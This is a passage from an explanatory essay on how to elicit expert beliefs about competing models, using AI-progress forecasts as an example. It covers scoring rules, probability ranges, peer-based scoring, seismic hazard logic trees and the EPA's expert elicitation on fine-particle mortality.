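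Her incentive to answer honestly is proportional to the probability she gives the scenario. If progress is fast, answering 60% instead of 80% costs her €4 on average. She gives fast progress a 20% chance, so her expected loss is 80 cents. It would be 56 cents for someone who gave fast progress the economists' average of 14%, and 4 cents for someone who gave it 1%. Cancelled payments therefore work worst for scenarios that experts consider unlikely, which are often the ones a planner knows least about.

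The elicitor can compensate by raising the prize. A prize of €500 restores Expert A's loss to €4, while a scenario with a credence of 1% would need a prize of €10,000. The prize must not depend on the expert's own reported credence, or she could raise her pay by understating it.

The incentive is even weaker if researchers instead ask for the probability that progress is fast and unemployment is high, and divide it by the credence in fast progress. A 20-point error in Expert A's within-model probability changes her answer to the combined question by only four points, which costs her 16 cents.

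Cancelling the payment when the condition fails also settles how the expert should read the word "if". In the earlier example of governments racing one another, the expert gives 42% supposing that rapid progress is coming, and 30% supposing that somebody brings it about. The payment stands whenever rapid progress occurs, whatever causes it, so it rewards the 42%. This payment rule is therefore unsuitable for an elicitor who wants to know the effect of an intervention.

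### What a single outcome can't reveal

Cancelled payments require someone to establish whether the model held. If the elicitor will observe only the outcome, payment can elicit only some of what the expert believes. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drug company that has studied what fraction of the population a new drug helps. A regulator wants to know everything the company believes about that fraction, but can check its report only by trying the drug on one randomly chosen person. The quadratic rule gives the company a reason to report its average estimate honestly, but no payment based on that single trial can reveal how uncertain the company is.

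The company's average payment depends only on how likely it thinks each trial result is, so two companies that agree on those probabilities will find the same reports equally profitable, whatever else they disagree about. Similarly, Experts A and B both give mass unemployment a 20% chance, so any payment that depends only on whether mass unemployment occurs offers them the same gamble. Such a payment can reveal their credence-weighted average but not the numbers used to calculate it.

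One outcome can be enough to infer an expert's credences if there are only two models and both are completely specified. Suppose a deck must be either 25% or 75% black, and an expert gives a 60% chance that a randomly drawn card is black. If c is her credence in the 75% deck, then 0.25 + 0.5c = 0.6, so c is 0.7. But if the deck might also be 50% black, more than one set of credences fits her answer.

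An elicitor can also learn more from an outcome with many possible values. Azrieli and colleagues use the German tank problem, in which an analyst estimates the size of a population whose members are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The elicitor can pay the analyst for her full belief about the total after observing the number on just one randomly chosen member, because each possible total makes a different set of numbers likely. Economic growth also has many possible values, but an elicitor could use it this way only if each account of AI development gave a full probability distribution for growth, which a scenario doesn't provide.

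### A second outcome under the same model

A second card can distinguish beliefs that one card cannot. Suppose one deck is known to be half black, and another is equally likely to be 25% or 75% black. The chance of drawing a black card is 0.5 from either. Now imagine drawing a card, putting it back, shuffling and drawing again. The chance of two blacks from the known deck is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the other deck, it is

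0.5 × 0.25² + 0.5 × 0.75² = 0.3125

Two black cards are more likely from the uncertain deck because both draws come from the same composition. If the first card is black, the deck is probably the 75% one, which makes a second black card more likely.

The two answers together give the variance of the chance of black across the models, weighted by the expert's credences. With w₁, w₂ and so on for the credences, and p₁, p₂ and so on for the chance of black under each model,

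P(black) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

P(two blacks) = w₁p₁² + w₂p₂² + …

The first line is the mean of the chances and the second is the mean of their squares. The variance is the second minus the square of the first, or 0.3125 − 0.5² = 0.0625. Its square root is 0.25, which is how far each possible deck's chance is from the average of 0.5. For the known deck, the variance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

An elicitor can pay for both answers with the quadratic rule without learning which deck was used. The elicitor can also check the answers for coherence, because someone who gives black a 50% chance can't consistently give two blacks less than 25%. But the rule gives little incentive to report the excess over 25%. With a €100 prize, someone who believes the chance of two blacks is 31.25% but reports 25% to save effort loses 39 cents on average.

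The variance doesn't determine the credences either. Someone who gives the 50% deck a credence of three-quarters, and an all-black and an all-red deck an eighth each, has the same mean and variance. She also gives the same chance of three blacks in a row, about 21.9%. The two beliefs differ only once there is a fourth draw, when the chance of four blacks is 16.0% under the earlier belief and 17.2% under hers. Azrieli and colleagues prove that extra draws allow the elicitor to pay for an increasingly accurate picture of the expert's belief. However, no finite number of draws is enough to elicit the belief's median or most likely value.

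For an AI forecast, a second draw would be another outcome that depends on the same account of AI development but is otherwise independent of the first. Suppose Experts A and B apply the probabilities of mass unemployment they gave for one country to each of two similar countries, and only the pace of AI connects the countries. Expert A gives a 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 13.0% chance that both countries suffer mass unemployment. Expert B gives a 0.8 × 0.24² + 0.2 × 0.04² = 4.6% chance. The variances are 0.09 and 0.0064, so the experts give different answers about both countries even though they share a forecast of 20% for one. The question does not have to mention models to reveal this difference.

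Two answers are still not enough to reconstruct Expert A's row. Suppose someone else gives fast progress a 30% chance, and mass unemployment a 66% chance if progress is fast and 0.4% if it is slow. That person would give almost exactly the same two answers as Expert A. Asking about a third country would help, because Expert A gives a 10.3% chance that all three suffer mass unemployment and the other person gives 8.6%.

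The independence condition is hard to meet. Countries trade with each other and share recessions, so high unemployment in one makes it more likely in the other, however fast AI progresses. Suppose Expert B thinks that if progress is fast and one country suffers mass unemployment, the other has a 50% chance of following. Her probability for both rises to 9.6%, and the formula gives a variance of 0.056, almost nine times the true figure. An elicitor would wrongly conclude that she thinks the pace of AI matters a great deal. Using the same country ten years later has a similar problem, because unemployment persists. Outcomes from unrelated industries might be better, and their probabilities don't have to be equal, because a pair of different outcomes reveals the covariance between their within-model probabilities. The elicitor still has to defend the assumption that the outcomes are related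 only through the model.

### Cautious experts and hedging

So far the expert has cared only about her average payment. Suppose instead that she is risk-averse and values money by its square root, so an extra euro matters less to her the more she is paid. If she gives fast progress a 20% chance, she will report 26% under the quadratic rule, because moving her report towards 50% brings the two possible payments closer together.

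If she also stands to earn about €80 from a cancelled-payment question when progress is fast, she will report 19% instead. She does this to shift some of her income to the case where progress is slow. This hedging between paid questions changes her stated credence even though her opinion is the same.

Elicitors usually prevent this by paying for one question chosen at random. To deal with risk aversion, they can let the expert's score determine her chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the size of her payment. Neither method deals reliably with ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities that the card-deck experiments measured.

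If Experts A and B are extremely averse to ambiguity, they will judge each possible report by its average payment under whichever account of AI makes that payment lower. Expert A's within-model probabilities are 5% and 80%. She will report 50%, since that guarantees her €75 and every other report pays less than that on average under one of her accounts. Expert B's are 4% and 24%, and she will report 24%. Both experts put the overall probability of the outcome at 20%, but an elicitor would see a large disagreement between their reports.

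Random payment can let people hedge. If a fair coin decides which bet counts, someone who bets on red from an unknown urn in one question and on black in another has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. She might accept both bets for that reason and appear not to mind ambiguity. Aydogan and colleagues had a volunteer pick the envelope before their session began, which may encourage people to treat each question as if it were the only one.

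The elicitor also can't assume that an expert who mixes her bets is hedging. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) attributes deliberate randomization to hedging, indifference and being unable to rank the options. In betting markets, longshots win less often than their odds imply and favourites more often, and *On the Observational Implications of Knightian Uncertainty* presents a model in which ambiguity can explain this pattern. If that explanation is right, the price of a bet on an unlikely AI scenario may overstate the scenario's probability.

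### Asking for a range

An expert who can't rank a bet against a lottery may not have a single probability to report. Economists model such a person with a set of probabilities, for example everything from 10% to 40%. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) describes Edi Karni's 2020 mechanism for eliciting the two ends of the range.

The expert first reports a lower and an upper probability. The elicitor then draws a number r at random between 0 and 1.

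- If r is at or below her lower figure, she receives a bet that pays a prize if the outcome occurs.
- If r is at or above her upper figure, she receives a lottery that pays the same prize with probability r.
- If r lies between them, she waits, and later chooses between the bet and the lottery, with a small fee deducted from every possible payment.

If the expert reports too narrow a range, she sometimes loses a choice she would have liked to postpone, and if she reports too wide a range, she pays a fee for a choice she could already have made. The mechanism assumes that while she waits she will receive some signal, which may be new information or only an impulse, and will choose according to it. Karni and Vierø state that if the fee is small enough, her unique best strategy is to report the true ends of her range.

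The fee would probably narrow the range the expert reports a little. Suppose the prize is €20 and she thinks her opinion after the wait is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 40%. If r is 39%, she will almost certainly choose the lottery, so the right to wait is worth a third of a cent to her. If she calculated this, she would report a range of about 12% to 38% with a one-cent fee and about 15% to 35% with a ten-cent fee.

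Karni also wanted to elicit second-order beliefs, which are how likely the person thinks each probability in her range is. *A Mechanism for Eliciting Second-Order Beliefs and the Inclination to Choose* (Karni 2018) had already proposed a way to measure how inclined people are to choose one option over another. With the quadratic rule, for example, the elicitor asks how likely the expert is to choose the bet over a 30% lottery after the wait, and she answers a. The elicitor then deducts a small multiple of (1 − a)² if she later chooses the bet, or of a² if she chooses the lottery. Her average deduction is lowest when a is her true probability of choosing the bet. The elicitor can trace out her second-order beliefs by repeating the question for other lotteries.

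If Expert A were to learn during the wait whether progress was fast, she would see a 20% chance that she would come to prefer the bet to a 30% lottery, and this 20% is her model credence. Her range would run from 5% to 80%, her two within-model probabilities. If the wait were only a week, she would learn little and her range would be narrow. So for someone who holds exact probabilities, the method measures how far she expects her opinion to move by a certain date. It recovers her views about models only if the evidence arrives before the outcome does.

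Bose and Daripa (2023) claim in *Eliciting second-order beliefs* that varying the prizes is enough to separate a person's probabilities from the weights she puts on them, provided that she follows the smooth ambiguity model.

### Matching a belief to a partly unknown urn

Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2026), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, elicit ranges without a waiting period and without assuming any weights over the range. They start from a standard method that finds an urn with a known share of red balls such that the person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on the event. For someone with a single probability, that share is her probability. For someone with a range, it also reflects her attitude to ambiguity:

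matching share = α × lower end + (1 − α) × upper end

where a higher α means more aversion. Someone whose range for an event is 50% to 90%, with an α of 0.6, has a matching share of 66% for the event and 26% for its opposite. But so does someone with a range of 65% to 75% and an α of 0.9. The shares can't tell the elicitor whether the person is very uncertain or only very averse to uncertainty.

The elicitor can solve this by making the urn as vague as the belief. The person is told that at least a share R of the balls are red and at least a share B are blue, but not what colour the rest are. The elicitor adjusts both shares until she is indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red, and also between betting against the event and betting on blue. Her probability range for the event then runs from R to 1 − B. Her attitude to vagueness cancels out if it affects the urn and the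 event in the same way, so the method would fail for a specialist who dislikes vague urns but enjoys betting on her own field.

The researchers tested the method on 233 students in France. Each student made a series of choices that narrowed down the urn, then checked the result on a slider with two cursors. At the end, a computer picked one choice to be played for €20. In theory, an expert could distort her answers to influence which choices might be played, but she would then report 0%, 100% or the full range from 0% to 100%. Only one student gave such answers for more than half of the events.

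In one experiment, students bet on the colour of a chip from a bag of 100 green and yellow chips, after seeing the results of earlier draws. The table gives the median width of their ranges in percentage points, and the median for students who stated a range without being paid for accuracy.

| Earlier draws | Share green | Width from paid choices | Width as stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48 | 50 |
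| 20 | 25% | 33 | 50 |
| 100 | 25% | 10 | 27 |
| 4 | 50% | 64 | 50 |
| 20 | 50% | 48 | 50 |
| 100 | 50% | 10 | 50 |

The ranges from paid choices narrow sharply as the evidence grows. In 80% of cases, they also contain the probability that Bayes' rule gives to someone who started with every composition equally likely. Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that stated ranges are a reasonable substitute in large surveys, though they may exaggerate doubt where information is plentiful. That conclusion is generous, because when half the draws were green, the median width of the stated ranges stayed at 50 points regardless of the number of draws. Students' average widths under the two methods correlated at only 0.23.

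The other two experiments used events outside the laboratory. Students' ranges were wider for marks in an essay-summary exam than in a more predictable mathematics exam. They were also somewhat wider for temperatures in Sydney than in Paris, but that difference could be due to chance. But each session took about an hour and covered only a handful of events, and the bets paid out the same day, which is impossible for an AI forecast for 2050.

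A simpler payment rule is unlikely to replace this scheme. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a proof that no continuous scoring rule with a single numerical payoff makes reporting the true range strictly best.

### When to prefer a range

A range doesn't show how likely its ends are. Expert A's range of 5% to 80% would be the same whether she gave fast progress a 1% or a 90% chance, so nobody could calculate her all-things-considered forecast from it. If she has evidence about which account is right, she can reflect it in a credence but not in a range.

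A range is better than an exact number when an expert has no credence to give, for instance because she has never compared the accounts or thinks the correct one is missing from the list. An exact number would then reflect the questionnaire more than her beliefs. A range is also enough for a planner who will prepare for mass unemployment if any credible account gives it more than a 10% chance.

Asking for a range of credences combines the two. If Expert A will say only that fast progress has between a 10% and a 40% chance, and keeps her within-model probabilities, her forecast lies between 12.5% and 35%. This range is much more informative than 5% to 80%, and it shows that her doubt is about the pace of AI.

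New information can widen a range instead of narrowing it. Karni and Vierø imagine an urn of blue, green and yellow balls in which someone thinks the share of blue lies between a third and two-thirds. When she learns that there are no yellow balls, her range for blue widens to between a half and one.

### Models that no event will settle

Some models can never be decisively tested. For example, one model might be that rapid AI progress causes accidents directly, and another that races between governments cause both. If the two models imply the same probability for everything anyone will observe, no payment based on events can distinguish experts who believe one from experts who believe the other. Other models would be settled only after the experts have died.

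Peer-based scoring replaces the missing event with other people's answers. In the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, each respondent picks an answer and predicts how many others will pick each one. The method rewards accurate predictions, and it also rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The second reward is

log (actual share choosing the answer / average predicted share)

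with a geometric average in the denominator. Suppose 30% of a panel say that the fast-progress account is right, when the average prediction was 20%. With natural logarithms, everyone who chose it scores log(30/20) = 0.41. If the other 70% chose the slow account and the average prediction for it was 80%, they score log(70/80) = −0.13.

This scoring encourages honesty if people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who finds the fast account convincing should expect more people to be convinced by it than the average respondent predicts, because most respondents aren't convinced themselves. The argument holds only if the group is large, the others answer honestly, and all respondents start from the same assumptions and differ only in what they have learned. An expert who knows she is eccentric violates the last condition. If she believes the fast account but expects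 only 15% to choose it, when the average prediction is 25%, her expected score is −0.51 for saying what she believes and 0.13 for denying it.

The best-known evidence comes from a survey of about 2,000 psychologists that Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec published in 2012. They told some respondents that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by the truth serum. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. This suggests that the incentive made people more candid. It doesn't show that the formula itself was responsible, because respondents who simply believed that honesty would increase the donation would have acted the same way. Admitting misconduct also differs from judging a model, since people know whether they have falsified data.

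Reciprocal scoring is a simpler method that pays forecasters for coming close to the median forecast of a separate group. The idea is that two groups who can't communicate have no better way to agree than to look for the truth. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed it in 2021, and found that on questions with known answers it produced forecasts about as accurate as those produced by a proper scoring rule.

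The main attraction of two-part elicitation is that a second group can answer questions about every scenario, including those that never happen. Nobody has to cancel a payment when a scenario doesn't happen, so the incentive to think about a scenario doesn't fall with its probability. The elicitor can score within-model probabilities and model credences separately.

One objection is that this rewards experts for predicting their colleagues' answers. Suppose an expert believes that mass unemployment has a 60% chance if progress is fast, but expects the other group's median to be 20%. Under a quadratic penalty with a €100 prize, she would expect to earn €16 less by honestly answering 60% than by answering 20%. Connacher Murphy mentioned scoring methods of this kind when defending the panel-vote question, which is open to the same objection.

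The objection matters less when people disagree because some haven't thought hard, since more thought should reduce their disagreement. It matters a great deal when their outlooks differ in lasting ways, as those of many AI experts do. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, a worried expert paid to match the sceptics' median probability of catastrophe should answer about 0.12%, and a sceptic paid to match the worried group's median should answer about 20%.

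An expert can be sure of her own view and know that her field is divided, so her predictions about colleagues are also a poor guide to her own uncertainty. Abdellaoui et al. describe a method by Qiu and Weitzel (2016) that assumes the two are the same. It would be safer to ask for her own probability without scoring it, and pay her only for predicting the other group's median. A large gap between her probability and her prediction would show that she knowingly disagrees with her colleagues, although the elicitor would have to rely on her goodwill for her own probability, which matters most.

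## Model weights in earthquake and air-pollution assessments

Engineers who build nuclear plants need to know how strongly the ground could shake once in thousands of years, which is too long to wait to pay experts for accurate forecasts. Since the 1980s, seismologists have run several rival models and asked experts how much weight each one deserves. The models calculate their own probabilities, so the experts only have to supply the model credences. Seismologists disagree about what the weights mean, although the method otherwise looks like an ideal form of two-part elicitation. In an American study of air pollution, experts had to supply both the model credences and the probabilities under each model, and some combined the two while others kept them separate.

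### From hazard curves to a weighted average

A seismic hazard calculation starts with a model of how often earthquakes of each size occur. A *ground-motion model* then predicts how hard an earthquake of a given size and distance will shake the site. Together, the two models produce a *hazard curve*, which gives the annual chance that shaking will exceed each level. Engineers often design for the level that shaking at the site has a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years, or about 0.21% a year.

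A *logic tree* is a diagram of the modelling choices, with a branch for each option and a weight on each branch. The next table gives invented figures for two ground-motion models, with shaking in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity.

| Shaking above | Model 1 (weight 0.6) | Model 2 (weight 0.4) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 g | 1.0% a year | 1.5% a year | 1.2% a year |
| 0.2 g | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.32% |
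| 0.4 g | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.06% |

The last column applies the law of total probability to each row. For 0.4 g, the sum is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.06%. Model 2 has less than half the weight but supplies 80% of the total. The experts' opinion of Model 2 therefore matters most for the violent shaking that engineers worry about. If they lowered its weight to 0.2, the average for 0.4 g would fall by a third, to 0.04%.

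Real trees have several levels of branches. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, gives the example of the Gutenberg–Richter law, which says that an area has 10^(a − bm) earthquakes of magnitude m or more, where a and b are constants for the area. Some seismologists prefer a different kind of model near active faults. An analyst who is unsure can put both kinds on the tree, then split the Gutenberg–Richter branch into values of b such as 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The analyst sets each second-level weight assuming that the first-level choice is correct. If the law has a weight of 0.6 and b = 0.9 has a weight of 0.3 given the law, the complete branch has a weight of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

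Weights for b strongly affect the predicted number of large earthquakes. With b at 0.9, an area has about 500 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more for each one of magnitude 7 or more, and with b at 1.1 it has about 2,000. Given the same record of small earthquakes, the lower value therefore predicts four times as many large ones. Bommer and Scherbaum warned in 2008, in a passage that Zanetti quotes, that experts don't know what such values amount to until they have seen a full breakdown of the resulting hazard. An elicitor can show experts the hazard implied by their provisional weights, but an expert with a firm opinion about the final answer may then adjust the weights until the tree produces it. Her weights would then no longer reflect what she thinks of the models.

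### Advocates and evaluators

A seismologist who has spent ten years on a ground-motion model can best explain what it implies, but is perhaps the worst person to judge how likely it is to be right. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, whose 1997 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the standard procedure, therefore separated these two roles. *A novel multiple-expert protocol to manage uncertainty and subjective choices* (Selva, Argyroudis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the committee had reviewed earlier hazard studies and concluded that their results often differed because of procedure rather than science.

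Under the committee's procedure, *proponents* formulate models and *evaluators* judge all the models on the list. A *technical integrator* chooses the models from the literature, assembles the evaluators and turns their judgments into weights. The same scientist can be a proponent of her own model in the first stage and an evaluator of other people's in the second. She remains responsible for her model, and the integrator is responsible for the final result. The procedure has four levels. The simplest needs only one expert to summarise the literature, while studies for nuclear plants can involve tens to hundreds of people.

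The committee wanted evaluators to agree that the final distribution represents them as a group or, at the least, the wider scientific community. It did not expect them to agree on which model is correct, or even to assign the models the same probabilities. A model's weight therefore need not match any evaluator's own probability for that model. An evaluator who is 90% sure of Model 2 can honestly endorse weights of 0.6 for Model 1 and 0.4 for Model 2 if she knows that most of her colleagues prefer Model 1. The LEAP question about a panel's vote allowed the same difference between what a respondent believes and what she expects others to say.

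The final weights also don't show how much the evaluators disagree. If six out of ten are certain of Model 1 and four are certain of Model 2, an equal-weight average gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If all ten agree that Model 1 is 60% likely, the average gives the same weights and therefore the same hazard curve.

Some elicitation specialists object to the committee's reliance on discussion, because strong personalities and reputations can sway a group. Selva and colleagues propose a compromise in which experts meet for moderated discussions, but a separate pool gives independent written judgments that a coordinator combines mathematically. This protects the judgments from group pressure but leaves open whether the pool's members should report their own credences or their view of what the field believes.

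### True, best or fit for use

A model's weight is hard to defend as the literal probability that the model is correct, although analysts usually describe it that way. Every ground-motion model simplifies the earth, so the chance that any of them is exactly right is close to zero. Yet the weights on a logic tree add up to one, which leaves no probability that all the models are wrong.

The weights could instead be the probabilities that each model is the best on the list. These can add up to one, but they don't justify the weighted average. If an expert learned that Model 1 was the more accurate for shaking above 0.2 g, she would know only that the true annual chance was closer to 0.2% than to 0.5%, not that it was 0.2%. Suppose she suspects that both models are too optimistic. She expects the true figure to be about 0.3% if Model 1 is the best and 0.8% if Model 2 is. If she gives Model 1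 a 60% chance of being the best, her own forecast is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5%, while the logic tree gives 0.32%.

Scherbaum and Kuehn, whom Zanetti also quotes, define a weight as a degree of belief that a model "is the one that should be used". This definition avoids claiming that any model is true, but the choice of which model to use depends on consequences as well as beliefs. An engineer might say that Model 2 should be used for a reactor because underestimating the shaking would be far worse than overestimating it. Her weight would then include some caution, and if a colleague added a safety margin, that caution would be counted twice in the design.

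What the weights mean also affects how to summarise the branches. Zanetti cites Abrahamson and Bommer (2005) for the option of using a high percentile of the models' estimates, usually the 85th or 90th. McGuire, Cornell and Toro replied in the journal's next issue with *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*. The mean is easier to calculate and can be used directly to compare average economic losses, and nearly all hazard studies now report it.

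In the two-model example, the mean for 0.2 g is 0.32%. The 85th percentile is Model 2's 0.5%, because Model 1 has only 60% of the weight. With so few branches, a small change in weight can make the percentile jump. For example, lowering Model 2's weight from 0.16 to 0.14 would reduce the 85th percentile from 0.5% to 0.2%, but the mean only from 0.248% to 0.242%.

A person who wants to minimise average losses should use the mean if the weights are her probabilities. If the weights are only grades for scientific merit, the mean lacks this justification. The percentile has the same problem, because it also treats the weights as exact shares of a total. The 85th percentile would then be the level that models with 85% of the total merit fall below, and it isn't clear why a reactor's safety should depend on that.

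### Near-copies and shared evidence

Suppose a panel gives Models 1 and 2 equal weight, so the average for 0.2 g is 0.35%. A second team then publishes Model 1b, which uses nearly the same equations as Model 1 and gives the same answer. If the panel now weights all three equally, the two versions of Model 1 have two-thirds of the weight, and the average falls to 0.3% even though nobody has learned anything new about earthquakes. Equal weighting distorts the average here even if every expert judges each model fairly, unlike in the car-fault experiment, where the make-up of the list swayed people's judgment.

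In a logic tree, the analyst can remedy this by first giving each family of models a weight of 0.5 and then dividing the first family's share between Model 1 and Model 1b. But deciding what counts as a family is difficult. The new Italian seismic hazard model, MPS19, combined 11 models of how often earthquakes occur. Five were area-based, two used no zones, two were physical models and two relied on geodetic measurements of the earth's surface. MPS19 weighted neither the models nor the families equally. Equal weights for all 11 models would have given the area-based ones 45% of the total, compared with 25% if each of the four families had an equal share.

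An expert also has good reason to trust an answer more when two teams reach it using different data and methods. In MPS19, only four of the ten data sets were used as input to more than one model, which limited the models' dependence on common data, but the models could still share assumptions.

MPS19's weights may count test results twice. The analysts gave each model one weight for its performance in tests against data and another based on experts' judgments, then multiplied the two and rescaled the products to add up to one. This resembles using Bayes' rule to update the experts' opinion with the test results, which works only if the experts have not already taken those results into account. Suppose two models earn performance weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the experts, having no other information, give them those same weights. The products are 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31.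 The better-performing model's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.69 because the test results are counted twice.

### Correcting a single model

The problem is harder for radioactive waste, because regulators want to know how a repository will behave over very long periods, and tests can hardly confirm models of that behavior. *Two methods for the structured assessment of model uncertainty by experts* (Zio and Apostolakis, 1996) describes two ways for experts to express doubt about such models, and its case study uses models of how water and contaminants move through fractured volcanic rock.

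In the *alternate-hypotheses* method, the analyst lists plausible models and experts judge how valid each one is, much as in a logic tree. In the *adjustment-factor* method, the analyst chooses one reference model and experts give a probability distribution for a factor that multiplies its predictions.

The two methods can give the same answer. Model 1 gives 0.2% for shaking above 0.2 g. An expert who assigns a 60% chance to a factor of 1 and a 40% chance to a factor of 2.5 gets 0.2% × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2.5) = 0.32%, the same as the weighted average. But Model 2's figure is 1.5 times Model 1's for shaking above 0.1 g and 6 times Model 1's for shaking above 0.4 g. The expert therefore needs a different distribution of factors for each level of shaking, while the same pair of model weights applies to the whole curve.

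An adjustment factor is more useful when the list of models is incomplete. An expert who thinks every published model is too low can give a factor above 1 without describing a better model. Even an expert who expects no bias may change the average. Suppose her factor has a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a ratio scale) with a median of 1 and a 90% chance of lying between a third and 3. Her average factor is then about 1.25, because tripling a prediction raises the average more than dividing it by three lowers it.

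However, the adjustment can merge the two judgments. "Multiply by 1.5" might mean that the true value is certainly 1.5 times the reference model's figure, or that the model has a 50% chance of being right and a 50% chance of giving half the true value. Only the full distribution distinguishes these cases, and it doesn't show why the model might be wrong. If new evidence favours Model 2, an analyst with weights can update them by Bayes' rule, but one with an adjustment factor may have to go back to the expert. Zio and Apostolakis present both methods as sensitivity analyses that help structure the experts' discussion, a more modest role than producing a final probability.

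### When the record is too short for weights

Historical records of strong earthquakes often cover only a few centuries, while a full test of a hazard model would need thousands of years of data. Zanetti argues that this lack of data makes the uncertainty "severe", meaning that nobody can assign it a meaningful probability. If an expert lacks the evidence for a precise probability of an earthquake, she probably also lacks the evidence for a precise probability that a model of earthquakes is correct.

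One reply is that an expert can always supply weights because they describe her state of mind, not the earth. Zanetti answers that the evidence itself is in doubt, and that a number is more precise than that evidence can support. Others defend the weights as a convenient translation of vaguer opinions. Experts on these panels often give only qualitative ratings, which an analyst then converts into numbers, but the conversion is partly arbitrary. If the experts call Model 1 "more plausible", one analyst might write down weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and another 0.8 and 0.2. For shaking above 0.4 g, the averages would be 0.06% and 0.04%, and the experts' ratings would give no reason to prefer either figure.

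Zanetti's remedy draws on work by the philosophers Brian Hill and Richard Bradley. Experts rank sets of probabilities by how confident they are in each, without putting a number on that confidence. For example, an expert might be highly confident that the annual chance of an event is no more than 5%, but have little confidence that it is 1%. The decision-maker then decides how much confidence to require, based on the stakes. If a €2 million wall would prevent a €100 million loss, it isn't worth building at a 1% chance, where the expected loss is €1 million. But a decision-maker who requires high confidence has to consider every probability up to 5%, where the expected loss is €5 million. If she guards against the worst case in that set, she will build the wall.

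*Policymaking under scientific uncertainty* (Roussos 2020) applies the same approach to hurricane insurance, where several models produce conflicting results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also reports confidence separately from likelihood, and its guidance says confidence is not a probability.

Zanetti uses MPS19's estimates of how many earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 Italy has in a year to show what a weighted average can hide. The models' estimates ranged from about 3 to about 17, with a weighted average of 5.7. The two models that the experts rated most highly gave 4.75 and 6.1. A panel torn between these two might be confident that the answer is near one of them and doubt the midpoint, 5.4. Zanetti would report both peaks. This is a fair point about communication, but his example assumes high confidence that one of the two models is right. Their expert weights were 0.224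 and 0.219, so if these weights added up to one across all the models, the panel gave more than half of the total to other models.

In the confidence approach, experts rank estimates of the final quantity, not the models behind them, so an analyst can't tell how the ranking should change if a discovery rules out one of the models. The analyst also can't calculate an all-things-considered forecast from a ranking without numbers. An expert with too little evidence for a precise weight of 0.6 could instead give a range, such as 0.4 to 0.8. In the two-model example, that range would put the chance of shaking above 0.4 g between 0.04% and 0.08%. It would also preserve her opinion of the models, which is a purpose of two-part elicitation.

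### Do fine particles kill?

Earthquake experts only weight the models, because a computer calculates what each one implies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed experts both to weight the models and to judge what each one implied when it studied fine particles, airborne specks less than 2.5 micrometres across. Prevented deaths made up between 85% and 95% of the monetary benefits in its earlier analyses of the Clean Air Act. The published studies reported confidence intervals, but these covered only statistical error, not the possibility that something other than particles was killing people in dirty cities.

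EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2006) describes interviews with 12 experts (eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one medical specialist). Each interview took about eight hours. The main question was how much annual deaths among American adults would change if the average level of fine particles fell permanently by one microgram per cubic metre. The experts gave a median, several other percentiles, and a minimum and maximum.

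The project team considered having experts build the answer from separate parts, but chose a mostly combined question. A pilot study with more parts had been too long for an eight-hour day, and the team doubted that 12 experts would agree on how the parts fit together. It also noted that research comparing the two approaches had produced mixed results, which is a reason for caution about two-part elicitation in general.

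The team made an exception for causality. Every expert stated the probability that particles cause deaths, but could choose whether to include any doubt about causality in the effect distribution. Five experts included it, and seven estimated the effect assuming a causal link, leaving the doubt for a later step. The table gives the experts' probabilities of a causal link.

| How the expert treated doubt about causality | Probability of a causal link |
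|---|---|
| Kept it separate | E 99%, L 99%, B 98%, D 95%, I 95%, G 70%, K 35% |
| Folded it in | F 100%, C 99%, J 99%, A 95%, H 90% |

In both groups, the experts' median estimates ranged from a 0.7% to a 1.6% fall in deaths. Only the second group's estimates include the possibility of no effect, so the matching ranges don't mean that the groups agreed. EPA acknowledged that the distributions were hard to compare and plotted the groups separately. The two experts who most doubted that there was an effect, G and K, were both in the first group, so their estimates leave out that doubt.

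Expert L's 99% applies to places with 18 micrograms of particles per cubic metre. He gave 75% for places with 7 micrograms. If he meant that particles kill at 18 but might not at 7, his doubt is about a *threshold*, a level below which particles do no harm. The questionnaire asked about thresholds separately, and only Expert K built one into his answer. Test interviews had already shown some confusion between the two questions. An analyst who used both the 75% and a threshold for Expert L could be counting the same doubt twice.

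### Counting a doubt twice, or losing it

Suppose two million adults die each year in a country, and an expert thinks a one-microgram reduction would prevent 1% of those deaths if the link is causal and none if it isn't. At Expert K's 35% probability that the link is causal, the expected number of lives saved is 0.35 × 20,000 = 7,000. An analyst who uses the effect estimate but overlooks the probability will report 20,000. If the expert has already included his doubt in the estimate, giving an average effect of 0.35%, and the analyst multiplies by 35% again, the result is 2,450.

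In the EPA study, leaving out the experts' doubt about whether the link is causal would be the more serious mistake, because the experts who included that doubt in their estimates had little doubt. The next table pools the 12 experts with equal weight. It uses their actual probabilities of a causal link and assumes that each expects a 1% effect if the link is causal.

| What the analyst does | Average effect | Lives saved a year |
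|---|---|---|
| Multiplies only the seven separate estimates | 0.895% | 17,900 |
| Uses all 12 estimates as given | 0.986% | 19,700 |
| Multiplies all 12 estimates | 0.882% | 17,600 |

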